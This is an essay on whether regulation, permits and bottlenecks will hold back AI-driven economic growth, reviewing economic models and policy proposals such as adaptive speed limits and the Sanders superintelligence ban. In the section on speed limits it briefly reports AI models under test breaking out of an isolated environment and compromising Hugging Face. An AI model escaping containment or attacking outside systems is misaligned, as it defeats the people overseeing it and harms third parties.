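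A toy example from MacAskill and Moorhouse can be used to estimate how much permits might matter. In it, automated factories can build an equal number of new factories in two years, and their owners devote three quarters of capacity to doing so. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, or about 32% a year, and reaches 16 times its original level in a decade. The example leaves out permits. If every new round of factories had to wait two years for approval, growth would fall to 15% a year, and there would be only four times as many factories after ten years. If there were only a single two-year wait at the start, growth would then continue at 32% a year, and the number of factories would still reach about nine times its original level by the end of the decade.

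It therefore matters a lot whether people give permission once or separately for each site. Builders could avoid much of the repeated wait by applying for new sites while still building earlier factories, or by getting approval for a whole industrial zone at once. Both would be workarounds in Amodei's sense, and a planning authority would have to agree to them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue instead that the limits may be overridden rather than worked around. They admit that fruit flies "don't have to navigate planning approval", but they think slow permits would hurt countries so much, economically and militarily, that governments would come under strong pressure to remove them. They add that only a few countries would need to do so.

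### Why regulation might fail to stop explosive growth

The most careful version of the argument that the limits will be overridden predates the current models. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, examined nine objections to the idea that AI could bring explosive growth. They judged it "unlikely" that regulation would block such growth, which they define as a probability of 10% to 33%.

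Their main reason is that AI able to replace most workers might multiply economic output many times over, which no recent invention has come close to doing. A government that prohibited it would be giving up that wealth, and perhaps military strength as well. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that rules have held back nuclear energy, but they think nuclear arms control is a better comparison for AI, because the incentives to get around restrictions are much stronger than they were for nuclear energy. Countries coordinate to limit nuclear weapons, but imperfectly, and some have built them anyway.

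They also expect restrictions to become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. At first a government can find the few companies with enough computers to train an advanced model. But programmers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that efficiency in image recognition doubles every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a training run that now needs a large data centre would need about 180 to 10,000 times less computing after ten years. To keep the restriction in force, nearly every country would have to watch more and more people for decades.

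This argument works well for restrictions on *training* AI but is much weaker for the permissions that AI's inventions need. Cheaper models don't make a chemical plant easier to hide, nor do they connect it to the grid. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that lawmakers could forbid AI to work in hospitals or courtrooms without human supervision. Inspectors could enforce that without global surveillance. Erdil and Besiroglu reply to such bans that, in their production formula, output can still rise enormously when people keep a minority of tasks for themselves.

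Large gains also do less to secure permission than they seem to, because the people who can refuse usually receive only a small part of them. A new factory might earn billions for its owners and the country but bring local residents mostly lorries and noise. Large gains make it easier to compensate those residents, and a government can overrule a local board, but arranging the payment or passing the law takes time.

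Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that history offers little evidence here, because they know of few, if any, technologies that could have raised output tenfold, and so of hardly any cases of governments trying to regulate one. They also note that their reasons depend on one another. For example, governments would find AI easier to restrict if it turned out to be less valuable than growth models predict. Overall, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, provided AI becomes able to do nearly all the work people do.

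### The technology tree

Two years later Erdil and Besiroglu sounded much more certain. With Matthew Barnett they had started Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose now. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, and say that barriers can only delay its arrival.

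They describe a "tech tree" in which each invention depends on earlier ones, and which people discover rather than design. As evidence, they point out that different people often invent the same thing at almost the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Separate civilisations also arrived at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, currency, tax officials and cities laid out in grids, although the Aztecs and the Spanish had had no previous contact.

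This is good evidence that technologies will be invented, but poor evidence that they will spread into wide use. The authors include the wheel, for example, among the things that separate civilisations invented. People in ancient Mexico made small clay animals that ran on wheels, but archaeologists have found no sign that they used wheels for transport, probably because they had no animals to pull carts. The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish also shows how much timing can matter. The two societies had a lot in common, but the Spanish had steel, guns and ocean-going ships first.

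Barnett and his co-authors discuss technologies that people seem to have stopped. They say restricting nuclear power was easy because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams could do the same job for nearly the same price. Human cloning, in their view, would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. They regard nuclear weapons as the real test because nothing else could replace them. Many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. They conclude that people can't stop a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, though they allow that people may be able to delay or regulate it.

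The rule explains the cases, but it is hard to test, because whenever people successfully restrict a technology, a defender can say afterwards that the technology had a good enough substitute or that its benefits would have come too slowly. Nuclear weapons are also a less one-sided example than the essay suggests. Eighty years after the first bomb, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could probably have built them. International efforts failed to prevent the weapon but seem to have slowed its spread considerably.

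The rule may even support the opposite conclusion when applied to the things AI might invent. Most new products compete with something people already have. A better battery competes with today's batteries, and a new factory competes with existing factories or other possible sites. By the essay's own reasoning, these are easy to block. A town can turn down one factory without deciding whether humanity will have advanced AI, so it may never feel the pressure that would supposedly make that larger choice impossible. Thousands of such refusals could still add up to a long delay.

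Three weeks after the essay, Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, published a reply titled *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025). *Technocalvinism* rejects total determinism and argues that people can achieve *differential technology development*, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others, usually protective ones relative to dangerous ones. This is a more modest claim than that people can abandon a technology for good, and most of the Mechanize evidence doesn't address it. The case of Hall and Héroult shows that the world would have had cheap aluminium around 1886 even if one of the two had not invented the process. It leaves open whether a government could bring a vaccine forward by five years, or hold back a dangerous laboratory technique until the vaccine was ready. Both technologies might arrive eventually, but their order could determine how many people died.

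Societies have also steered technologies on a large scale. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers switched to others. Barnett and his co-authors could fairly answer that substitutes were available. But companies did much of the work on those substitutes because restrictions were coming, so whether a substitute exists may depend on what people decide.

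### "Inevitable" and the next ten years

A technology can be inevitable and still arrive late. If rules and local opposition held economic growth at 2.5% a year until 2046, and it then jumped to 30%, Barnett and his co-authors would have been right that resistance only delays the outcome, and Cowen's forecast would have been right for twenty years. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 estimate would also be consistent with this, because it covers the period to the end of the century and they doubt only that regulation could preserve ordinary growth for several decades.

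The historical examples in the Mechanize essay are also consistent with long delays. According to the essay, American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years, but a five-year delay would take up half of the coming decade. Britain's ban on exporting machinery lasted into the 1840s, although smugglers evaded it from early on.

Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse do make claims about speed, but they count from a future event. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if current trends continued for another year or two. His 5 to 10 years would then end between 2032 and 2038, so the compressed century of biology might or might not be complete ten years from now. MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade begins when AI can match human researchers, and their few years of lag would be added to that decade.

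These forecasts depend on how long objections last as well as on whether they eventually fail. Erdil and Besiroglu list as an open question whether regulators delay more valuable technologies for less time, and how much less. If delays get much shorter as a technology's value rises, permits for the most valuable inventions might take months. But the length of a delay may depend more on who has to agree and what they personally stand to gain or lose. In that case, a planning board might not decide much faster even when an invention would bring the world enormous benefits.

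## Whether people should keep the power to slow things down

A planning board that delays a useful factory for two years may be a nuisance or a safeguard. We can't decide which it is by forecasting how long the board will keep its power to delay. Cowen expects human bottlenecks to last and would like to remove many of them, while some people who fear the bottlenecks won't last want to strengthen them.

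### Reasons to keep the limits

The most common reason for caution is that some harms are irreversible. People can't unlearn a discovery the way a city can close a badly sited factory. As Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, write in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to". In a milder case, schools that depend on language models may find it impossible to give them up, even if pupils turn out to learn less.

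Delay also gives people time to learn about a technology's side effects, some of which appear only after years. A society that has adopted the technology in only a few places can still abandon it when they appear. Safety researchers and legislators can use that time to prepare.

A third reason, consent, doesn't depend on how things turn out. If a project puts people at risk, they arguably have a right to refuse it, even if experts are right that the risk is small. But the right to refuse usually goes to whoever is already there. Residents can speak at a hearing about new housing, but the people who would move in mostly can't, because nobody knows yet who they are. Consent is therefore a good argument for letting the public decide, but a weaker one for giving every affected group its own veto.

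### When waiting is worth the lost output

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) worked out when delaying the adoption of a new technology is beneficial. In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, a disaster eventually strikes and damages each sector using the technology in proportion to how powerful the technology has become. Some of those sectors then can't switch back.

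Nobody knows at the start whether the technology is dangerous, but each year without a disaster makes it less likely. A sector should switch once

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (old output lost for good + lasting net damage)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate of disaster if it is, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The terms in brackets are totals over all future years, with later years counting for less.

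In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They set λ at 5% and η at one half, and discount the future at 4% a year. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

In a sector in the middle of that range, damage would be three times output. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and the new technology produces 13% more than the old one. But the right-hand side of the formula is about 44% of the sector's yearly output, so the sector should wait. The two sides balance only after about 35 years. The most dangerous sectors should wait even longer, and the whole economy takes about 40 years to switch.

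If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. People should adopt the better technology more slowly because the damage grows along with the technology. At a 4% discount rate, permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year weighs about 71 times as much as its first year alone, compared with 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. Delay also sacrifices relatively little, because most of the benefits lie far in the future anyway.

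However, faster improvement doesn't delay adoption in every sector. By the same formula, the safest sectors should adopt the faster-improving technology after about nine years, compared with 18 for the slower one, because it pulls ahead of the old technology more quickly. If the possible damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster improvement always means people should adopt sooner, so the paradox applies only to technologies whose damage could exceed that output.

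The 60-year figure shouldn't carry much weight. By then the new technology would produce nearly three times as much as the old one, and the probability that it is dangerous would be just over 1%. The last sectors delay adoption that long only because the model assumes that damage would grow forever and nobody would repair it. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so it can't directly describe explosive growth. It also assumes that the new technology improves at the same pace whether or not anyone uses it. If firms improve a technology mainly by using it, waiting would slow that improvement, a loss the model leaves out. Acemoglu and Lensman call the work a first attempt and note that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

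Their result about private firms is more robust. A firm that bears only part of the damage will switch to the technology too early, and firms may also switch in the wrong order. A social media company, for instance, might profit from AI-written disinformation that damages democracy. A uniform tax on the technology would slow every firm but leave the order unchanged. The economists suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors can use the technology freely while high-risk sectors must wait until a set date. Regulators would need to know at least roughly which sectors are dangerous.

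### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger simply because time passes. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that if regulators instead discover harms mainly by watching people use AI, it is generally better to adopt it faster, so that the harms come to light and regulators can react. The case for speed is stronger if people can stop using the technology afterwards.

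People learn about some dangers by using a technology and about others only as time passes. A hospital finds out whether its staff trust an AI system too much by letting them use it, but a drug's slow-acting side effect takes years to appear, however many patients receive the drug. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In the model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator does, but it is more inclined to gamble because it takes a large share of the gains or bears only part of the harm.

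Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that the regulator should set an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology itself, using only what it knows, and makes that path a ceiling. The firm may scale up to the ceiling untaxed but may not exceed it. The ceiling rises faster after reassuring evidence and stops rising after bad news.

A speed limit works even though the regulator knows less than the firm. A firm that likes to gamble would normally go as fast as the limit allows, which is the result the regulator would have chosen. If the firm holds back, it has probably seen something worrying, and its caution helps everyone else. No other rule guarantees society a better outcome in the worst case. Among the rules that match this guarantee, a speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later have a reason to abandon.

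The theorem doesn't determine how high the ceiling should be, who should set it, or how anyone would enforce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave those questions to democratic debate. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed in late July that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). An adaptive limit would have to account for both incidents like that one and the years in which little went wrong.

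### Keeping AI a tool, or banning what comes next

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, he argues that people should build "Tool AI" but not systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. Systems with one of these features, such as a program that plays only Go, would remain legal. Systems with two would need much more care.

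Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions themselves. Where a system acts alone, he thinks its makers should have to guarantee limits on what it can do, by stating a probability of failure and justifying that number. Engineers already do this for other safety-critical machines. He hopes AI will eventually help prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always switch a system off. Such proofs are now feasible only for short programs and simple properties.

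He thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping there, because biologists and engineers with powerful tools could still make rapid progress. He admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that rushing is riskier than waiting, because people may lose everything if they rush, and almost everyone still benefits if they wait until the technology is safe.

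Whether "almost everyone" is right depends on how long the wait is. Around 60 million people die each year, less than 1% of the world's population, but more than a billion would die during a 20-year wait. Nobody knows how many of them more advanced AI could have saved, so this figure is only an upper limit on the loss. Aguirre's argument still holds if the danger is human extinction and the wait reduces it substantially, but it is much weaker if a long wait reduces the risk only slightly.

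The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would make a similar idea US law. It defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and MeriTalk reports that courts could force offending companies to dissolve.

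The bill might reach further than its name suggests. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors say in their press release that today's models can already automate such research. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies are developing now. This seems a fair reading, though the sponsors may intend the bill to do this.

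Congress has not passed the bill. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass, since Republicans control Congress and President Trump opposes broad federal oversight. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In November, Casar said he wanted a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed only at AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it.

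The Act's pause fits the speed-limit model better than its permanent ban does. The pause ends when a regulator is ready to judge new evidence, so it could be the first stage of an adaptive limit. The permanent ban would stay in place regardless of new evidence unless Congress changed the law. Aguirre's proposal is more flexible than the ban because he would let people build the forbidden systems once someone could guarantee that they were safe.

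### The people who lose from delay

Delay also harms people, but they are harder to identify. If a regulator approves a drug that kills people, their families know whom to blame. If it approves a good drug two years late, some patients die in the meantime, and their families may never learn that the drug would have helped. Officials therefore have more to fear from approving too early than from approving too late. Delays in housing and energy also have victims who are hard to identify, such as the tenant who pays higher rent because nobody built the flats next door.

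Human Progress, a project of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that rich countries still make plenty of discoveries but have become bad at putting them to use. American environmental impact statements take almost four years on average, with a median of about two and a half. Builders in Taiwan or South Korea can finish an advanced chip factory in a year and a half, while in the United States the permit alone may take three to five years. Some obstruction is self-interested. Many electric utilities earn a guaranteed return on what they build, so they have reason to use regulatory procedures against local batteries and small grids that would make new power lines unnecessary.

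At an interest rate of 7%, delaying a project by four years reduces the present value of its benefits by about 24%, and delaying it by two and a half years reduces it by about 16%. These figures assume that the review holds up the project for that whole time. A developer who uses the time to raise money and finish the design loses less.

The cost of delay to the whole economy is much harder to estimate. Human Progress says that American productivity grew by more than 2% a year from the 1920s to the early 1970s and by less than 1% in most years since, and largely blames policy. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington research organisation, is more cautious. It cites a study of four decades of company data in which firms were getting at least as many ideas per research dollar as before and were still turning ideas into growth. Something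 else was slowing all firms down. EIG suggests that regulation may be one cause, along with an ageing population and the slower spread of ideas between firms. But it also cites research in which federal regulation alone could not explain the decline in business dynamism, so the whole slowdown cannot be attributed to permits.

A different objection is that speed is the wrong thing to control. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders imagine an AI assistant for doctors. It could give each doctor more time with patients, or a manager could use it to give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. Market incentives determine which happens, and a pause would not change them. Schneier and Sanders would rather tax profits, enforce competition law and make companies pay for the energy they use. Their argument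 is convincing for harms that come from who controls AI, but less convincing for a model that escapes its test environment, which would be dangerous under any tax system.

### Limits chosen on purpose and limits that arose by accident

Much of this disagreement is easier to handle if one separates deliberate limits from accidents of procedure. A limit is deliberate when someone has named the harm, applied the limit where that harm is likely, and said what evidence would justify lifting the limit. For example, a rule that a new drug must pass a toxicity test is deliberate, but a three-year wait for the test because the agency has too few staff is accidental.

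A rule made for one purpose can accidentally serve another. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act to make federal agencies consider environmental damage, but the reviews it requires could also slow an industrial explosion by delaying a robot factory. By contrast, a bill that Sanders introduced in March would deliberately slow AI by halting construction of new data centres until Congress protects the public from it (U.S. Senate, 2026).

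Accidental limits have some advantages as safety measures. They already exist, so nobody has to win a vote to create them, and they may slow dangers that no legislator has thought of. Someone worried about automated factories might reasonably hesitate to repeal every slow permit requirement before anything better is in place.

But an accidental limit delays the wrong things. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the most dangerous uses should come last. Environmental review instead delays projects that disturb land or water, so a wind farm may wait for years while a program that finds security holes in hospital computers needs no permit. Dangerous software may therefore arrive before the power lines and laboratories that would help people defend themselves.

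Delay also does less good if nobody uses the time. Waiting helps in these models because people learn whether the technology is dangerous and act on what they learn. An agency reviewing a factory's effect on a wetland isn't studying whether the robots inside could escape human control. Researchers elsewhere might be, but their findings would not affect the permit decision.

No one can count on the limit lasting, either. Human Progress recommends that governments approve important factories and research laboratories within months if they meet clear standards. Legislators could adopt that reform to get cheaper energy or more chips, and remove a delay that someone had been relying on, without ever discussing AI risk. AI could also shorten the queue by helping officials process applications. Legislators could repeal a deliberate limit too, but its defenders would at least know that the vote was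 about removing it.

People who want fewer delays and people who want more safety can therefore agree on more than they often assume. Amodei, for example, wants both stricter control of AI models and faster approval of drugs, and these positions are compatible. A legislature could speed up approval for laboratories that work on batteries while keeping strict controls on those that work on dangerous viruses. The hard cases are technologies whose dangers nobody can yet classify, because someone must decide in advance what a deliberate limit should cover.

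## How much one slow step can hold back a fast process

A slow permit delays a project by the same amount whether or not anyone intended the delay. The effect on the wider economy depends on how the slow step connects to the other steps. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously each group takes such bottlenecks.

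### Steps that follow one another

Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and seven years to test and approve. If AI cut the design time to nothing, the drug would arrive in seven years instead of ten. Designing it ten times faster would bring the total to 7.3 years, so any further speedup in design would save less than four months. Halving the time for testing and approval would save more than eliminating design time, bringing the total to 6.5 years even if design still took three.

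The saving adds up when each generation of a technology builds on the last. If researchers need the trial results of one drug before they can design its successor, five generations take 35 years instead of 50.

Many projects don't wait for one another, though. A company that starts 20 drugs a year will eventually finish work on 20 a year, whether each one takes ten years or seven. A long sequence of steps delays each project but doesn't by itself reduce how many are finished each year. Instant design would cause a one-off surge, because three years' worth of half-designed drugs would be ready for trials at once. Testing them all would depend on trial capacity.

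### A gatekeeper with a fixed number of places

Suppose hospitals can run 100 drug trials a year and 10% of the drugs they test succeed, which makes ten new drugs a year. If AI raises the number of proposals from 100 to 1,000 a year, hospitals still run 100 trials and still get ten new drugs, unless somebody chooses better candidates. The other 900 proposals join a queue that grows each year by nine years' worth of trials.

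If better proposals from AI raise the success rate to 30%, the same 100 trials yield 30 drugs, three times as many. This gain can't exceed tenfold, because at that point every trial succeeds. But better drugs may also need smaller trials. If hospitals are short of patients, drugs with twice the effect would let them run about four times as many trials, by the rule of thumb behind Amodei's forecast. Together, the two changes would yield about twelve times as many drugs without any new rule.

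All of this depends on telling good candidates from bad ones before the trial. If an AI system can invent 1,000 drugs but can't rank them, the hospitals' trials will still produce the same ten successes.

Delays also grow before an office reaches full capacity. In the textbook model of a queue, applications arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to decide. The average time from filing to decision, in years, is then 1 divided by the office's spare yearly capacity. An office that can decide 100 applications a year takes about five weeks if it receives 90, and a year if it receives 99. A 10% rise in applications therefore makes the process ten times slower. Hiring enough staff to decide 110 a year would bring the wait back to about five weeks, so a long delay may be cheap to remove if whoever runs the office wants to remove it.

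AI can also use up an office's capacity. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, quotes the journalist Callum Williams on a resident who opposes a planning application and gets GPT-4 to write a 1,000-page objection in five minutes. Someone at the planning office then has to answer it. Officials can use AI to read such documents, but the queue still gets longer if the law entitles every objector to a considered reply from a person.

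### From one project to a whole economy

An economy is more flexible than a single project. If permits hold up new flats, people can spend their money on other things and builders can look for work elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu represent this flexibility with a standard production function:

Y = A × (average of Iᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is productivity, and Iᵢ is the amount of resources put into task i. The number ρ (rho) measures how well tasks can replace one another. At ρ = 1 they are perfect replacements, and only the total amount of work matters. Below zero they are complements, and the lower ρ is, the more a shortage at one task reduces output. As ρ approaches negative infinity, the scarcest task alone sets output.

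Erdil and Besiroglu then suppose that machines take over all but a share f of the tasks, and do them so cheaply that these tasks no longer hold anything back. (When ρ is negative, a huge input raised to the power ρ is close to zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the average.) The people and equipment that used to do those tasks move to the ones that remain, which each get 1/f times as much as before. Output rises by a factor of

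f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

If a tenth of the tasks remain and ρ is −1, that is a 100-fold increase.

The increase has two parts. Taking away nine tenths of the work raises output tenfold, and putting ten times as many resources into the rest raises it tenfold again. Nobody can do the latter if the remaining task is a permission that only one office can give. An engineer whose job AI has taken can't go and sit on the planning board. If nothing can move, each remaining task keeps the resources it already had, and output rises by only

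f^(1/ρ)

That is 10-fold at ρ = −1 and about 1.8-fold at ρ = −4. With a tenth of the tasks left, the increases compare as follows:

| ρ | Freed resources move to the slow tasks | Nothing can move |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1,000-fold | 100-fold |
| −1 | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| −2.3 | 27-fold | 2.7-fold |
| −4 | 18-fold | 1.8-fold |

When nothing can move, using the value −1 is the same as adding up the times of steps in sequence. In the drug example, trials and approval take seven of the ten years, so f is 0.7. The formula gives a speedup of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, which is the improvement from ten years to seven.

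The calculation adds a condition to Erdil and Besiroglu's claim that output could still rise enormously when laws reserve some tasks for people. The claim holds only if the people whom machines replace can take up the reserved tasks. If a law requires a human doctor in the room, for example, hospitals can hire more doctors. But when a law requires the consent of one particular committee, nobody else can give it, so the right-hand column is the better guide. A legislature could change that by letting the committee's staff decide routine cases.

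How long the increase takes also matters. A 100-fold rise amounts to growth of 30% a year only if it happens within about 17 years, and a 10-fold rise only if it happens within about nine. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the change could take longer.

### How strongly tasks depend on one another

Erdil and Besiroglu take their values for ρ from research on how easily American firms substitute machines for workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), and ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ. The study they use puts σ between 0.45 and 0.87, so ρ lies between −1.2 and −0.14. They say only values below about −2 would prevent a massive increase in output, and that such values are perhaps implausible.

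With a tenth of tasks left unautomated and resources free to move, ρ = −1.2 gives a 68-fold increase in output. The other end of the range gives about 140 million-fold, which isn't credible because the formula assumes unlimited machine work on every automated task. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI adds only nine times the existing input, output can't rise more than tenfold even with every task automated. They also say they have no good information about f, the share of tasks left unautomated. If that share were a quarter instead of a tenth, the 100-fold increase at ρ = −1 would shrink to 16-fold, or to 4-fold if no resources could move.

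Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti read the evidence differently in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They derive the same formula for the case where nothing moves, but they measure f as a share of income instead of a share of tasks, an advantage because statisticians already collect the income figures. They set σ at 0.3, so their ρ is about −2.3.

They cite a review of many studies that also favours 0.3, along with newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7, but argue that all such estimates are upper limits. When machines get cheaper, firms also give them new tasks. In the statistics this looks like easy substitution of machines for workers, even if one task can't replace another at all. The argument seems right, and it counts against Erdil and Besiroglu's range, which relies on substitution between tasks being the same as substitution of machines for workers. It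 doesn't show how far below the estimates the true figure is.

According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. One would expect the share to fall if computing is a complement to other work and its price falls faster than its use grows.

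### Jones's weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones, like Cowen, points to America's long record of steady growth. He notes that desktop computers now have 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet their users are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, or which hypothesis to test. Human attention is the scarce input in this example, and the worker doesn't need anyone's consent.

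His estimates of the gains from partial automation are small. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and Jones told Stanford alumni in May that an infinite supply of it would make the country only 2% richer. That figure corresponds to σ = 0.5, and with the 0.3 that he and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be under 1%. In their joint paper, output rises by about 18% when infinitely productive machines take over cognitive work that earns a third of GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, reports a gain of 19% from automating half of all economic inputs. At σ = 0.3, automating half of all inputs would raise output by 35%, so the essay presumably uses a lower σ or counts inputs differently.

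These calculations hold everything else fixed, so they leave out whatever the programmers replaced by AI produce in their next jobs and any new uses people find for free software. The calculated gains also become much larger as automation spreads. Jones told the alumni that making 17 of 20 links in a chain infinitely strong "can have modest effects". If the links are equally important and σ is 0.3, the formula puts the gain at about 125%. That is small compared with the infinite improvement in the links, but it would more than double everyone's income.

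Jones also thinks weak links could bring harm sooner than benefits. Large gains require nearly all the links to work, but an attacker has to break only one. His examples are a hacker who uses AI against the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### When machines also do the research

The gains described so far happen only once. For growth to keep accelerating, AI would have to speed up invention itself. In a 2019 model that Jones and Tonetti build on, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. But if people still have to do some steps in research, growth can stay limited even when machines do almost everything, because progress then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" (quoted in The Gradient).

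The Gradient gives the example of a laboratory where AI summarises the published papers, but people still have to move fluids between test tubes and an ethics board still has to approve the study. It also quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who compares invention to a class project in which nobody may leave until everyone has finished. Clancy concludes that automating only part of invention does not speed it up at all.

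That is too strong for the next few decades. Jones and Tonetti simulated an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. In one version, where AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. Growth rises for the next 75 years even if people must always do 3% of the tasks. It then falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their own work.

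In the other version, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's newer figures, growth reaches 13% by 2040.

Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may stay with people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A good enough robot might eventually do either, but a law can reserve decisions about permission for people however capable machines become. The version in which 3% of tasks are never automated is therefore a fair picture of a society that never gives those decisions to AI. People there might hardly notice the slowdown for several decades.

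A historical estimate in the same paper suggests a larger loss from rules that keep machines out of new tasks. If American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while their machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. The estimate depends heavily on when firms automated each task, and Jones and Tonetti got those dates by asking ChatGPT. If firms actually automated half as fast as those dates imply, machines might have improved hardly any faster than people, which would remove most of the basis for the estimate.

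Critics mostly accept that weak links limit growth but expect people to remove them sooner. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because they think automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. That speed depends on engineers when the task is technical, but when a step requires permission, it depends on when the people with the power to refuse agree to give it up or use it faster.

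### Whether progress is an average

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that slow fields need not hold back the average pace of progress. Suppose there are ten equally important fields. If nine continue at today's speed and the tenth moves at 91 times that speed, the average is ten times today's speed. Fields that need nobody's permission could therefore deliver a century of progress in a decade, even if drug trials went no faster than they do now.

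A simple average is equivalent to setting ρ to 1. If the ten numbers instead describe complementary inputs to an economy, and one becomes 91 times as plentiful while the other nine stay the same, output rises by only 11% at ρ = −1.

The right calculation depends on what one wants to measure. The average is a fair measure of how much people know, since a theorem is still a discovery even if a drug is stuck in a trial, but it is a poor measure of how well people live. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of a pizzeria that gets better at making pizza the more it makes. Eventually people have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, and a better way of making pizza may not help with those. American data show a similar pattern. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, productivity in computer manufacturing grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017,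 while productivity across private business has grown by only 1.2% a year since 1950.

The averaging reply is stronger if fast fields help slow ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if experiments are scarce, it will be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research to designing the most useful ones and analysing the results. Better design and analysis would have the same effect as raising the success rate in the hospital example. They could multiply what each trial yields several times, but the trials would still be necessary unless regulators agreed otherwise.

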